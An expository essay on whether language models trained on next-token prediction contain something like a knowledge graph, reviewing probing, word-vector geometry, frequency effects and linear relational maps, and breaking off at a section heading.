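# Does next-token prediction give a language model a knowledge graph of concepts?

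## What a knowledge graph is, and what would count as finding one in a language model

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by labelled, directed links, such as a "capital of" link from Paris to France. People and programs build these graphs deliberately, fact by fact, and anyone with access can inspect them. Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and nobody enters facts into it. Yet the trained model usually answers correctly when asked which country has Paris as its capital, or which continent that country is on.

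A language model may answer questions about concepts correctly because training has left something like a knowledge graph inside it. Or it may have learned statistics about which terms occur near each other that are good enough to yield right answers most of the time. A few correct answers can't show which explanation is right, since we would expect them in either case. People may also mean different things by a "graph of concepts" in a model. They may mean good answers, a tidy arrangement of internal vectors, or a store of facts that the model draws on, and a model could have any one of these without the others.

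### A small knowledge graph

*Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020), a long tutorial, traces the phrase back to at least 1972 and its modern use to Google's announcement of the Google Knowledge Graph in 2012. Definitions still conflict. The tutorial defines a knowledge graph broadly, as a graph of data that is meant to hold knowledge of the real world, with entities as its nodes and relations between them as its edges. Wikidata, which volunteers maintain, is a well-known public example.

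The unit of such a graph is the triple, written (subject, relation, object). *A Survey on Knowledge Graphs* (2020) defines a whole graph as three sets: the entities, the relations, and the facts, where each fact is one triple. Seven triples are enough for a working example:

- (Paris, capital of, France)
- (Lyon, city in, France)
- (Madrid, capital of, Spain)
- (Santiago, capital of, Chile)
- (France, located in, Europe)
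- (Spain, located in, Europe)
- (Chile, located in, South America)

The simplest query replaces one term of a triple with a variable. For example, (Paris, capital of, ?x) returns France. The same stored triple is enough for the reverse query, (?x, capital of, France), which returns Paris. A reverse query may return several answers, as (?x, located in, Europe) does here.

A query can also follow several links in a row. Following "capital of" and then "located in" leads from Paris to France to Europe, although no triple contains both Paris and Europe. Links can be followed backwards too. A query for the capitals of European countries starts at Europe, follows "located in" back to France and Spain, and then follows "capital of" back to Paris and Madrid.

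All of this depends on the labels and the arrows. Without labels, the graph would connect both Paris and Lyon to France but would not show which is the capital. The arrows are needed to show that Paris is the capital of France, rather than France being the capital of Paris.

A query can also return nothing, as (Lyon, capital of, ?x) does. How to interpret a missing link is a matter of convention. For large, incomplete graphs, Hogan and colleagues favour the open-world assumption, under which a missing link means the fact is unknown, not false. Some definitions require more than stored links, such as a reasoner that applies rules like "all capitals are cities" to derive new facts. The definition that requires only stored links is demanding enough for the question about language models.

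### How a language model gets from text to a prediction

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains next-token prediction with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. During training, the model receives the opening of a real passage, and an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights (the numbers that govern its computation) so that the token that came next would get a higher probability given the same opening. Training lowers −log p(next token | preceding tokens), averaged over the training text, and this quantity is defined without reference to entities, relations or truth.

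A model trained to predict the next token might still know something about Louisiana. Herrmann and Levinstein quote a version of the opposing argument from Shanahan, who wrote in 2022 that a bare language model does not "really" know anything, since all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. They reply that this argument infers how a system does a task from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans still track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Their reply seems right, but it shows only that a model could have knowledge. A model might predict text well by storing facts or by some simpler method, and we can't tell which from the training objective.

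Almost all current language models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of such models, give the standard account of their computation. Take the prompt "Paris is the capital of". The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a long list of numbers that is the same for "Paris" in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the vector at "of" can take in something about "Paris". An MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small neural network that works on each position separately, then transforms what is there. Both add their results to the running vector. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ computes:

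h′ℓ = hℓ₋₁ + Attentionℓ(hℓ₋₁)

hℓ = h′ℓ + MLPℓ(h′ℓ)

Here h₀ is the embedding, and hℓ is the hidden state, the vector that represents a token in its context at layer ℓ. Hidden states contain much more information than embeddings. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how the early layers add facts to the hidden state of a name such as "Miles Davis", including that he played the trumpet, so that about halfway through the model the vector contains the information needed for a later prediction.

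After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the hidden state at the last position. The model takes the dot product of that vector with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. "France" is the most likely next token if its output vector gives the highest score. Each token therefore has an embedding, which the model uses when the token appears in the prompt, and an output vector, which it uses when the token is a candidate for prediction (some models use the same numbers for both). Predicting "France" from "Paris" involves the embedding of "Paris" and the output vector of "France", while predicting "Paris" from "France" involves the embedding of "France" and the output vector of "Paris". In a knowledge graph, one triple covers both directions, and it isn't obvious that a transformer has anything equivalent.

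There is also no single place in the model to look for a triple. A fact might be encoded in the embeddings, the MLP weights, the hidden states those weights produce, or some combination of these.

### Present in the model, or used by it

Researchers usually read hidden states with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from them. To find out whether a language model represents continents, one could collect its hidden states for several hundred cities, label each with the right continent, fit a linear classifier to most of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy would show that information about continents is present in the hidden states and easy to extract, but not that the language model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of probing, treats this disconnect between the probe and the original model as the method's main limitation.

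*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network in which a probe can recover a value that doesn't affect the output. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal units. The first computes i + j, the second computes i + j + k, and the third copies k. The output copies only the second unit. Given 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit will recover i + j perfectly, but replacing that 5 with any other number would leave the output at 9.

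Probes can also mislead by picking up a property that merely correlates with the intended one or, if they are powerful enough, by fitting patterns in noise. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control task, in which researchers shuffle the labels at random and train the probe again. If the probe does nearly as well on the shuffled labels, its success on the real ones is little evidence that the model represents the property. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, add that the structure may already be in the data, which a control task doesn't rule out. Counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear picture of geography and of some social relations, so a probe that recovers geography from a language model doesn't show that training built anything beyond those counts.

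To show that a model uses information it encodes, researchers need to intervene by changing a hidden state or a weight and observing the output. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a 2017 experiment by Radford and others, who had trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When the experimenters fixed that neuron's value at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive text. This intervention provides a different kind of evidence from a correlation between the neuron's value and the mood of the reviews.

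One could apply the same approach to Paris by replacing the part of a hidden state in which a probe reads "Europe" with the corresponding part from "Santiago", then checking whether the model places Paris in South America. Researchers call this activation patching. One could also delete the information. If the probe reads a yes-or-no property along a direction w, subtracting (h·w / ‖w‖²)w from the hidden state h removes its component along w. A drop in performance suggests that the model was relying on that component.

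Interventions also have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues caution that if nothing changes after a deletion, the model may have kept a second copy elsewhere. An edit may also do too little or too much, so *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures completeness (how fully the edit changes the target property) and selectivity (how far it leaves everything else alone).

### Five tests of a usable graph

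With these tools, "the model contains a usable knowledge graph" breaks down into five claims that evidence can bear on separately.

1. The links are typed by relation. Spain stands in one relation to Madrid and in another to Europe, and the model should give the right object for each. A strong association between "Spain" and "Madrid" isn't enough.

2. The links have direction. This involves two demands, and a model could meet one without the other. It must not confuse (Paris, capital of, France) with its reverse, and it should be able to use the fact from either end.

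3. The links can be chained. The model should get from Paris to Europe by way of France. That particular example would be a poor test, because "Paris" and "Europe" occur together in countless texts and the model could have learned the pair directly. A proper test needs two entities that training never brought together.

4. People can read the links out accurately and consistently. An answer should survive rephrasing: "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe one state of affairs. Negation is a harder check. Herrmann and Levinstein, in earlier work of their own, re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to separate true sentences from false ones. The original data included "Paris is the capital of France" but no sentences of the form "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between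 40% and 60% once they added negations, even when the probes had had some training on other negated sentences. Whatever the probes had found, it wasn't truth. Gaps matter here too. A graph query about an unrecorded fact comes back empty, whereas a language model, as *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023) points out, will guess an answer even where it never learned one.

5. The model itself relies on the links. If an intervention makes Santiago the capital of France, then answers that depend on that link should change with it, including the continent. This is the test that a probe alone can never pass.

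Earlier lists overlap with this one. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for saying that a model has something like beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject areas, and use. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) cites five abilities from AlKhamissi and others (2022): access to knowledge, editing, consistency, reasoning, and explainability. Neither list specifically includes typed or directed links. A model that tags whole sentences as true or false could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements reasonably well without having any internal structure resembling a graph.

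A model can partly satisfy any of the five. It might pass for capitals but fail for company directors, and Li and colleagues suspect that the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems is a model of the world that works only in some contexts. Partial success can still be useful. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) argues that language models could not replace explicit knowledge bases but could greatly help people extend and curate them.

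### Four views of what training leaves behind

On the first view, a model learns correlations between terms and answers questions about relations based on how strongly words are associated in particular contexts. On the second, the model handles many relations with a linear relational map, which multiplies the subject's vector by a matrix and adds an offset to get the object's vector. The other two views concern how the model stores facts. In an associative memory, the weights store each fact as a separate entry in a lookup table. In a geometric memory, the model learns to arrange the entities' vectors so that their positions reflect how the entities are related, even if those entities never appeared together in training.

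More than one of these four views can be true. A linear map describes how a model reads a relation off a vector but leaves open how the fact got there, and one model may handle different relations in different ways. A model that stores facts in a lookup table could still have a knowledge graph, since some graph databases store their triples that way. But the views predict different results on the tests. If a model learns only correlations, it should have trouble with the type and direction of relations. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) expect a lookup table to return single facts precisely but make chains very hard to learn. They expect a map of entities to make chains easy but recall approximate.

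## The view that models learn correlations between terms

On the correlation view, a language model links Paris with France because the two terms occur together in text far more often than chance would predict. Unlike the links in a knowledge graph, counts of word pairs have no labels, and the count for a pair goes up by the same amount whether someone writes that Paris is the capital of France or that France is the capital of Paris. The view is much stronger when we consider the counts for all words together, because a large table of correlations contains patterns that no single entry reveals. Analogies, the order of the months and rough maps can all be recovered from such a table.

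### From word counts to word vectors

Raw counts measure association badly, since common words occur near everything. "Paris" probably appears near "the" more often than near "France". Researchers correct for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Let P(i) be the probability of word i, and P(i, j) the probability that words i and j appear within the same short stretch of text. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words is:

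PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))]

Suppose P(Paris) is 1 in 10,000 and P(France) is 1 in 5,000. If the words were independent, they would occur together with probability 1 in 50 million. If they actually occur together with probability 1 in a million, that is 50 times as often as expected by chance, and the pair's PMI is log 50, or about 3.9. PMI is zero when a pair occurs together as often as expected by chance, and negative when it does so less often.

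Word2vec, a method that Mikolov and others introduced in 2013, learns one vector for each word. Training brings the vectors of words that often occur together into alignment and pushes the vectors of unrelated words apart. It never computes a PMI. Even so, the resulting vectors approximately factorise a table of PMI values, which means that the dot product of two words' vectors comes close to the PMI of those words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, review the mathematics behind this. To a good approximation, word2vec training minimises

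Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the vector for word i. If x is the ratio inside the logarithm above, Mᵢⱼ is 2(x − 1)/(x + 1), which nearly equals log x when x is close to 1. For x = 1.5, the two values are 0.40 and 0.41. The match is poor for strong associations, since M can't exceed 2. The Paris–France pair above would get 1.92 rather than 3.9.

The compression matters more than the exact formula. Karkada and colleagues use the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, so their table has 625 million entries. If each word gets a vector of 1,000 numbers, the vectors contain only 25 million numbers in total, so training can at best keep the patterns that account for most of the table. Each pattern is an eigenvector of M and assigns one number to every word. Its eigenvalue measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. A word's first coordinate comes from the pattern with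 the largest eigenvalue, its second from the next largest, and so on.

### Why king minus man plus woman gives queen

The best-known property of word2vec vectors is that king − man + woman lands near queen. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives this by assuming that each word has a list of attributes and that each attribute influences which words occur nearby independently of the others.

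The words king, queen, man and woman can show how this works, using two yes-or-no attributes. Let r be +1 for royal words and −1 for the rest, and let g be +1 for female words and −1 for male ones. Suppose that two words with the same royal status occur together 1.6 times as often as they would by chance, and two words with different status 0.4 times as often. For gender, let the factors be 1.2 and 0.8. These numbers are invented, but they fit the model. The attributes act independently, so the factors multiply. King and queen occur together at 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times the chance rate, king and man at 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 times, and king and woman at 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 times.

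Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, so the PMI of any two words has the form

PMI(i, j) = c + a·rᵢrⱼ + b·gᵢgⱼ

where a = ½ log(1.6/0.4) ≈ 0.69, b = ½ log(1.2/0.8) ≈ 0.20, and c ≈ −0.24. For king and queen this gives −0.24 + 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.25, which is log 1.28, as it should be. The constant c is the same for every pair and makes no difference to an analogy, so we can ignore it. What remains is the dot product of vectors of the form (√a·r, √b·g):

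| Word | r | g | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | −1 | −1 | (−0.83, −0.45) |
| woman | −1 | +1 | (−0.83, +0.45) |
| king | +1 | −1 | (+0.83, −0.45) |
| queen | +1 | +1 | (+0.83, +0.45) |

King − man is (1.66, 0). The gender coordinate cancels because both words are male, leaving only the difference in royal status. Adding woman gives (0.83, 0.45), which is exactly the vector for queen.

The same argument works for any number of attributes, however strong or weak each one is, provided that the vectors have enough coordinates. With a single coordinate in this example, that coordinate would represent the stronger pattern, royalty, and king and queen would have identical vectors. The logarithm matters too, because the table of raw ratios contains further patterns for combinations of attributes, and these make the analogies less accurate as the vectors get longer. Korchinski and colleagues tested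 this on Wikipedia with a standard set of 19,544 analogies in 13 families, such as singular to plural and country to nationality. Vectors from the logarithms did better than vectors from the ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as the researchers added coordinates.

In the basic model, every combination of attributes has a word, which isn't true of real languages. But the analogies still held up very well when Korchinski and colleagues simulated 12 attributes, kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise to the counts. They leave open the problem of ambiguous words like "bank", which has several meanings, each with its own attributes, all mixed together in its counts.

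Symmetric, unlabelled co-occurrence counts can give rise to something like the typed, directed links of a knowledge graph. Suppose the vectors for "Paris", "France", "Madrid" and "Spain" encode which country each word relates to and whether it names a country or a capital. Then Paris − France + Spain gives Madrid, so the vector Paris − France works roughly as a "capital of" label. The link also has a direction, since subtracting that vector from Madrid gives Spain. This works as long as the relation behaves like an attribute that many words share. Capitals probably meet that condition because people write about them in similar ways, but the relation between a company and its founder seems much less regular.

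### Links between words that never occur together

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos tested in 2020 whether the arithmetic depends on sentences that mention kings and queens together. According to Korchinski and colleagues, the analogies survive the removal of every sentence that contains both members of a pair such as king and queen, man and woman, or actor and actress.

The attribute model explains why. With eight attributes, there are 256 words and 65,536 entries in the table. Deleting the association between every word and its opposite-gender counterpart changes only 256 of those entries. The total size of this change (its norm) is on the order of √256 = 16, while the attribute patterns have eigenvalues on the order of 256. The gender pattern is spread across the whole table, because king and queen also differ in how often they occur near "actor", "woman" and every other gendered word.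 In a version of the test on Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for the matching pairs to zero instead of removing sentences, and analogy accuracy barely fell.

So even on the correlation view, a model can link two terms that never appeared together in training. If it relates two such entities correctly, it may have chained two stored facts, but it may also have filled in the missing association from what the entities share with other words. A good test for a graph has to rule out the second explanation by using a fact that nobody could guess from other associations, such as which of two otherwise similar people founded a particular company. The deletion experiments don't show that correlations could supply a fact of that kind, because they leave all the other evidence about gender in place.

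### Circles, timelines and maps

Attributes such as royalty are either present or absent, but many concepts vary continuously. Researchers have found that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that a linear probe can read the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of events, from a model's hidden states. Karkada and colleagues trace all of these shapes to the way the distance between two months, years or places mainly determines how often they occur together.

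Take the months, and let C(m) be the association between two months that are m months apart. The row of the table for February contains the same numbers as the row for January, shifted one place to the right, with December's number moving round to the front. Now multiply the table by a wave that goes through one cycle a year. For month i, the result is

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12), where λ = Σₘ C(m) cos(2πm/12)

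The sine terms cancel because C is the same forwards and backwards in time. The wave changes only in size, so it is an eigenvector of the table. The matching sine wave is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue λ. Month i therefore has coordinates √λ cos(2πi/12) and √λ sin(2πi/12), up to a common scale, and the twelve points lie on a circle in calendar order.

Waves with two, three or more cycles a year are also eigenvectors. They have smaller eigenvalues because the association between months falls off smoothly with distance, so they add ripples to the circle without destroying it. A pattern that is the same for every month only shifts the whole circle. Years don't wrap around as months do, so their curve stays open. In the Wikipedia vectors, it has kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute these to the many articles about the wars, which make those years unlike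 their neighbours.

American states are spread unevenly over two dimensions, so there is no neat formula for them. Karkada and colleagues instead built a table in which the association between two states depended only on the distance between their centres, and computed the table's patterns numerically. The largest patterns varied slowly across the map, much like those they found in word vectors and in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model.

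The same theory explains why a linear probe can recover dates and coordinates. A sum of waves can approximate a straight line from the earliest year to the latest, and the vectors consist of waves. The approximation improves as the probe uses more of them. For a timeline, doubling the number of waves roughly halves the bound on the squared error, while halving the bound for a map takes about four times as many waves. Karkada and colleagues confirmed the prediction for the years 1900 to 2020 with vectors built entirely from Wikipedia pair counts.

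Li and colleagues warned against reading too much into a probe that recovers geography, as Gurnee and Tegmark's did. These results support that warning and extend it to timelines, but they don't show that the maps in large models come only from pair counts. A map also isn't a set of facts, since we can't tell from the distance between Paris and Lyon on the map which city is the capital.

Here too, deleting the associations between words leaves the shapes largely intact. Karkada and colleagues reset the associations among all twelve months to the chance level, then built vectors of 1,000 numbers from the altered table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the deleted associations. Many other words carry seasonal information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse holds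 for "beach". Ten such words, together with the months, were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

This result depends on compression. Vectors with as many coordinates as there are words could reproduce the edited table exactly, including its gaps. Shorter vectors can only approximate the table, so they keep the seasonal pattern that runs through the whole vocabulary, and that pattern fills in the missing entries.

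### From word pairs to next-token prediction

Word2vec learns from unordered pairs of words, whereas a modern language model learns which token follows a whole passage. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the analysis to next-token prediction. It uses a table with a row for each token and a column for each context in the training text. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context and 0 otherwise. The average of each column is then subtracted from every entry in that column.

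A vocabulary might have only four tokens: France, Spain, Paris and Madrid. If only "France" ever follows "Paris is the capital of", subtracting the column average of 0.25 leaves France with 0.75 and the other three tokens with −0.25 each. If all four tokens follow "The train left for", every entry in that column becomes zero, because the context doesn't narrow down the next token.

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the token's output vector and the context's final hidden state, so the vectors and hidden states together factorise a table of scores for every context and token. Zhao and Thrampoulidis find that after very long training, the directions of the vectors depend on whether a token ever follows a context, not on how often. If a token never follows a context in the training data, training can always reduce the loss a little by lowering that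 token's score, so the gap between its score and those of the tokens that do follow grows without limit. The differences among the tokens that do follow settle at finite values that reflect their frequencies, so the growing gaps eventually dominate and determine the directions.

The main patterns in this table often correspond to meanings or grammatical classes. In a toy dataset of sentences like "The organism that grows roots is…", the largest pattern separated animals from plants. A two-layer transformer learned that distinction by the 20th pass through the data, and finer ones later. For real text, Zhao and Thrampoulidis used 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts each from a collection of simple stories and a collection of Wikipedia articles. Single patterns were hard to interpret, but words that had the same signs on the five to seven largest patterns formed recognisable groups, including past-tense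 verbs, months and numbers. They also found meaningful groups in the word vectors of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

The correlation view is harder to refute if it covers correlations with whole contexts rather than single words. "Paris is the capital of" and "The capital of France is" have separate columns, and so do "Paris is the capital of" and "Paris is twinned with". A model can therefore respond to the type and direction of a relation, at least for phrases that appeared in its training data, without storing anything that resembles a triple. Objections that consider only unordered word pairs do not apply to this version of the view.

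But a table with a separate column for every training context has no column for a new one. People constantly give language models prompts that never appeared in training, and the models often answer them correctly. To explain this, we need to know how a model computes a new context's vector from the words in it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis leave this out of their analysis by letting the training process choose each context's vector freely, as if no network had to compute it.

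### Frequency as a predictor of recall

If models learn facts as correlations, they should recall a fact better when its terms occur together more often. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, using OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text is public. For each of 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the training documents that contained both its subject and its object. Then they queried saved copies of the model from different stages of training.

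The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's count and the probability of correct recall was weak after 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, but it had reached 0.95 by 30,000 steps, or about 125 billion tokens. At 400,000 steps it was 0.93. Recall of English facts reached about 80% by 50,000 steps and improved little after that, although the model eventually trained on about eight times as much text. In 2025, Merullo and others reported that frequency played a similar role in English, and also connected it with linear relational maps.

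Frequency is a weaker predictor of whether a model will recall an individual fact. Liu and colleagues picked the best frequency cut-off for each language and predicted that the model would recall every fact above it and none below. The rule's accuracy ranged from 60% in Spanish to 84% in Greek. In English it was 82%, but the model recalled around 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it would recall all of them would have been almost as accurate. In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts that fell below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are common, and find that transfer is largely limited to relations that involve names.

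Raw counts also ignore how exclusively two terms go together. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) illustrates the problem with company headquarters. Even if both companies occurred equally often with their locations, a model might find NVIDIA's easier to recall than Apple's, because "Apple" turns up in so many unrelated contexts. The study's alternative is to multiply the PMI of the subject and object by the probability that they occur together:

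I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log [P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

This measure is higher for pairs that are both frequent and specific. The researchers computed it for 12,468 facts by searching 2.3 billion paragraphs of training text, and they queried four models of 1.1 to 13 billion parameters about each fact 400 times. When they grouped facts with similar values, the measure explained 78% to 84% of the variation in average accuracy, compared with 68% to 75% for raw counts. The gain was smaller for single facts, where the typical error fell from roughly 24–26 percentage points to 22–24. Specificity clearly adds information, but the measure still includes frequency, so the comparison doesn't show that frequency is unimportant.

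None of this settles why frequency helps. Documents that mention both Paris and France often state or imply that Paris is the capital of France, so a model building a knowledge graph would also learn such facts better when more documents stated them. Supporting the correlation view requires evidence that a model follows the association even when the question asks about a different relation.

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tested whether BERT and related models, earlier models trained to fill in blanks, rely on how often terms occur together. They wrote prompts for the correct relation and for others with the same kind of answer, such as "is a product of" and "was sold to". Then they estimated how much more often a model chose an object because it occurred most often with the subject. For the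 basic version of BERT, this effect was 18.5 percentage points, compared with 3 points for having seen the exact sentence in training.

That effect is substantial, but the model's answers could still depend heavily on the relation. In one of their examples, the model answered "Apple" when asked whose product Safari is, and "Boeing" when asked to whom it was sold. The second answer is absurd, but Boeing isn't the term most strongly associated with Safari. Elazar and colleagues also estimated the effect from existing data rather than by retraining models on altered text, so the estimate assumes that they accounted for everything that influences both the counts and the answers. We would need separate evidence to know how much newer models confuse association with fact, especially under negation or when a question reverses the relation.

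### The gap between the theory and a full transformer

Correlations explain a great deal of what researchers find inside language models. We should expect a system that compresses co-occurrence statistics to have a readable map, a circle of months, a consistent offset between related words and a strong effect of frequency. Evidence that a model contains a graph of concepts therefore has to come from something else. Karkada and colleagues also cite several studies which found that transformers learn simple correlations between tokens before more complex ones, so later training may well build on pair statistics.

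However, Karkada and colleagues prove their results only for word vectors, which are simpler systems, and then check whether the shapes in larger models look similar. The match in Gemma 2 2B is good but imperfect. They left out the largest pattern in its vectors for American states because it reflected whether a state's name took up two tokens, as "New York" does, rather than geography. Years that end in the same digits also had similar vectors, because each digit is a separate token.

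In their analysis of next-token prediction, Zhao and Thrampoulidis assume that vectors have at least as many coordinates as the vocabulary has tokens. Gemma 2 2B is far from meeting this condition, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and hidden states of 2,304 numbers. Their proof about the order in which a model learns patterns also uses a squared-error loss, which language models don't normally train on. They list the fit between their framework and real transformers as an open problem.

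In word2vec-style vectors, "May" lies away from the other months because its counts mix the month with the verb, and Karkada and colleagues had to exclude it when they computed the circle of months. Gemma 2 2B places "May" with the other months when given the prompt "The month of the year is May", because the context makes the meaning clear, and the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer. Attention and the MLPs perform a computation here that no fixed table of word pairs can, and nobody has yet derived that computation from the statistics of the training text.

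## The view that relations are linear maps between representations

Researchers can also approximate a transformer's computation directly, without deriving it from the training text. On the linear-map view, for some relations, the layers between a subject's hidden state and the model's answer do roughly the same thing as multiplying the subject's vector by a matrix and adding an offset. Each relation would have its own matrix and offset, which would give the model something close to the typed, directed links of a knowledge graph. There is good evidence that such maps exist, but it is less clear that they correspond to relations such as "capital of". A map may instead pick out a broader property, such as the country something is associated with.

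The idea predates large language models. In 2001, Paccanaro and Hinton proposed linear relational embedding, which represents each entity as a vector and each relation r as a matrix Wᵣ. If (s, r, o) is a fact, multiplying the subject's vector by Wᵣ should give roughly the object's vector. Other versions add an offset:

o ≈ Wᵣs + bᵣ

Paccanaro and Hinton chose this format for representing relations. Hernandez and colleagues looked for it in language models, where nobody had chosen it.

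### What a matrix can do that an offset cannot

The word2vec analogies, such as Paris − France + Spain = Madrid, represent a relation only as an offset. Adding the same offset to two different vectors always gives two different results. This is a problem for a relation like "city in", which maps both Paris and Lyon to France.

An example with invented two-dimensional vectors shows the difference. A city's first coordinate is +1 if it is French and −1 if it is Spanish, and its second is +1 if it is a capital and −1 if it isn't. The output vectors are (3, 2) for "France" and (3, −2) for "Spain". The model predicts the country whose output vector has the larger dot product with the final hidden state.

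The offset from Paris to France is (2, 1). Adding it to Lyon gives (3, 0), which has a dot product of 9 with both France and Spain. Adding it to Madrid gives (1, 2), which scores 7 for "France" and −1 for "Spain". No other offset would work either. The score for "France" exceeds the score for "Spain" by four times the second coordinate of the sum, and adding the same offset to Paris and Madrid leaves their second coordinates equal, so they always get the same answer.

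Now let W be the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), and let b be (3, 0):

| City | s | Ws | Ws + b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) | France |
| Lyon | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) | France |
| Madrid | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) | (3, −2) | Spain |

The matrix moves the information about the country into the coordinate that distinguishes the two output vectors and discards the information about capitals. We can't reverse the matrix exactly because (3, 2) could have come from either Paris or Lyon.

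### Estimating a map from the model's own computation

For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", Hernandez and colleagues take s to be the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis", usually from an early or middle layer. They take o to be the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The model's computation from s to o is a function F, with o = F(s). Because F passes through many non-linear layers, a matrix may not approximate it well.

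To find the best candidate, they calculate how o would change if s changed very slightly. If raising the first coordinate of s by 0.01 raises the second coordinate of o by 0.02, then the entry of W in the second row and first column is 2, as in the example above. The full table of these rates of change is called the Jacobian. In GPT-J, the 2021 model that they mainly study, hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so the table has nearly 17 million entries. They average it over eight subjects from the same relation:

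W = average of ∂F/∂s

b = average of F(s) − (∂F/∂s)s

Each of the eight prompts also contains the other seven facts as examples, to indicate what kind of answer should follow. This procedure has an advantage over an ordinary probe because the map isn't trained on correct answers. It therefore can't have learned the facts by itself, and it summarises what the model already computes.

However, when Hernandez and colleagues compared pairs of subjects in four relations, the estimated map understated the change in o by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3. They correct for this by multiplying W by a constant, which is 2.25 for GPT-J. An exactly linear function would not need this correction, because its rates of change would be the same everywhere.

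### Which relations have a good map

A map is faithful to the extent that its predictions match the model's. Hernandez and colleagues test each map on subjects they didn't use to estimate it, and count how often its most likely token is the same as the model's. They include only facts the model recalls correctly. Their 47 relations cover facts, common sense, grammar and stereotypes, with more than 10,000 subject–object pairs.

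For 48% of the relations, they found robust maps that recovered the objects for a majority of the subjects. They also tested whether they could use the map to change the model's answer, and the last column of the table gives the results.

| Relation | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation → stereotyped gender | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Verb → past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
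| Country → capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Star → constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Landmark → country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Company → headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person → mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Company → chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Average faithfulness was 0.59. It fell to 0.17 when Hernandez and colleagues set W to zero, which left only the offset b and gave every subject the same answer. A map of the form s + b, which lacks the matrix, also did worse than the full map. The full map itself did worse when they applied it to the subject's embedding instead of a later hidden state, so it depends on what the early layers add to the embedding.

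The maps were stable under rephrasing. For capitals, faithfulness stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 across four prompts, including "The capital of … is" and one phrased as a question. For people's occupations, faithfulness was much lower but also varied little, from 0.41 to 0.46.

GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of dozens of companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched more than 6% of those answers at any layer. They conclude that the model must compute this relation in a more complicated, non-linear way. They got the worst results for relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

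A search can fail even when a linear structure exists, since eight examples may be too few to find it. Using more facts per relation, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found linear encoding of objects' output vectors where the earlier method had found none. Hernandez and colleagues may also have counted some false successes, because they compared only the first token of each answer. A map could get credit for "University" without identifying which university. This hardly matters for most relations, because the first token almost always identifies the answer.

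### Running a map backwards

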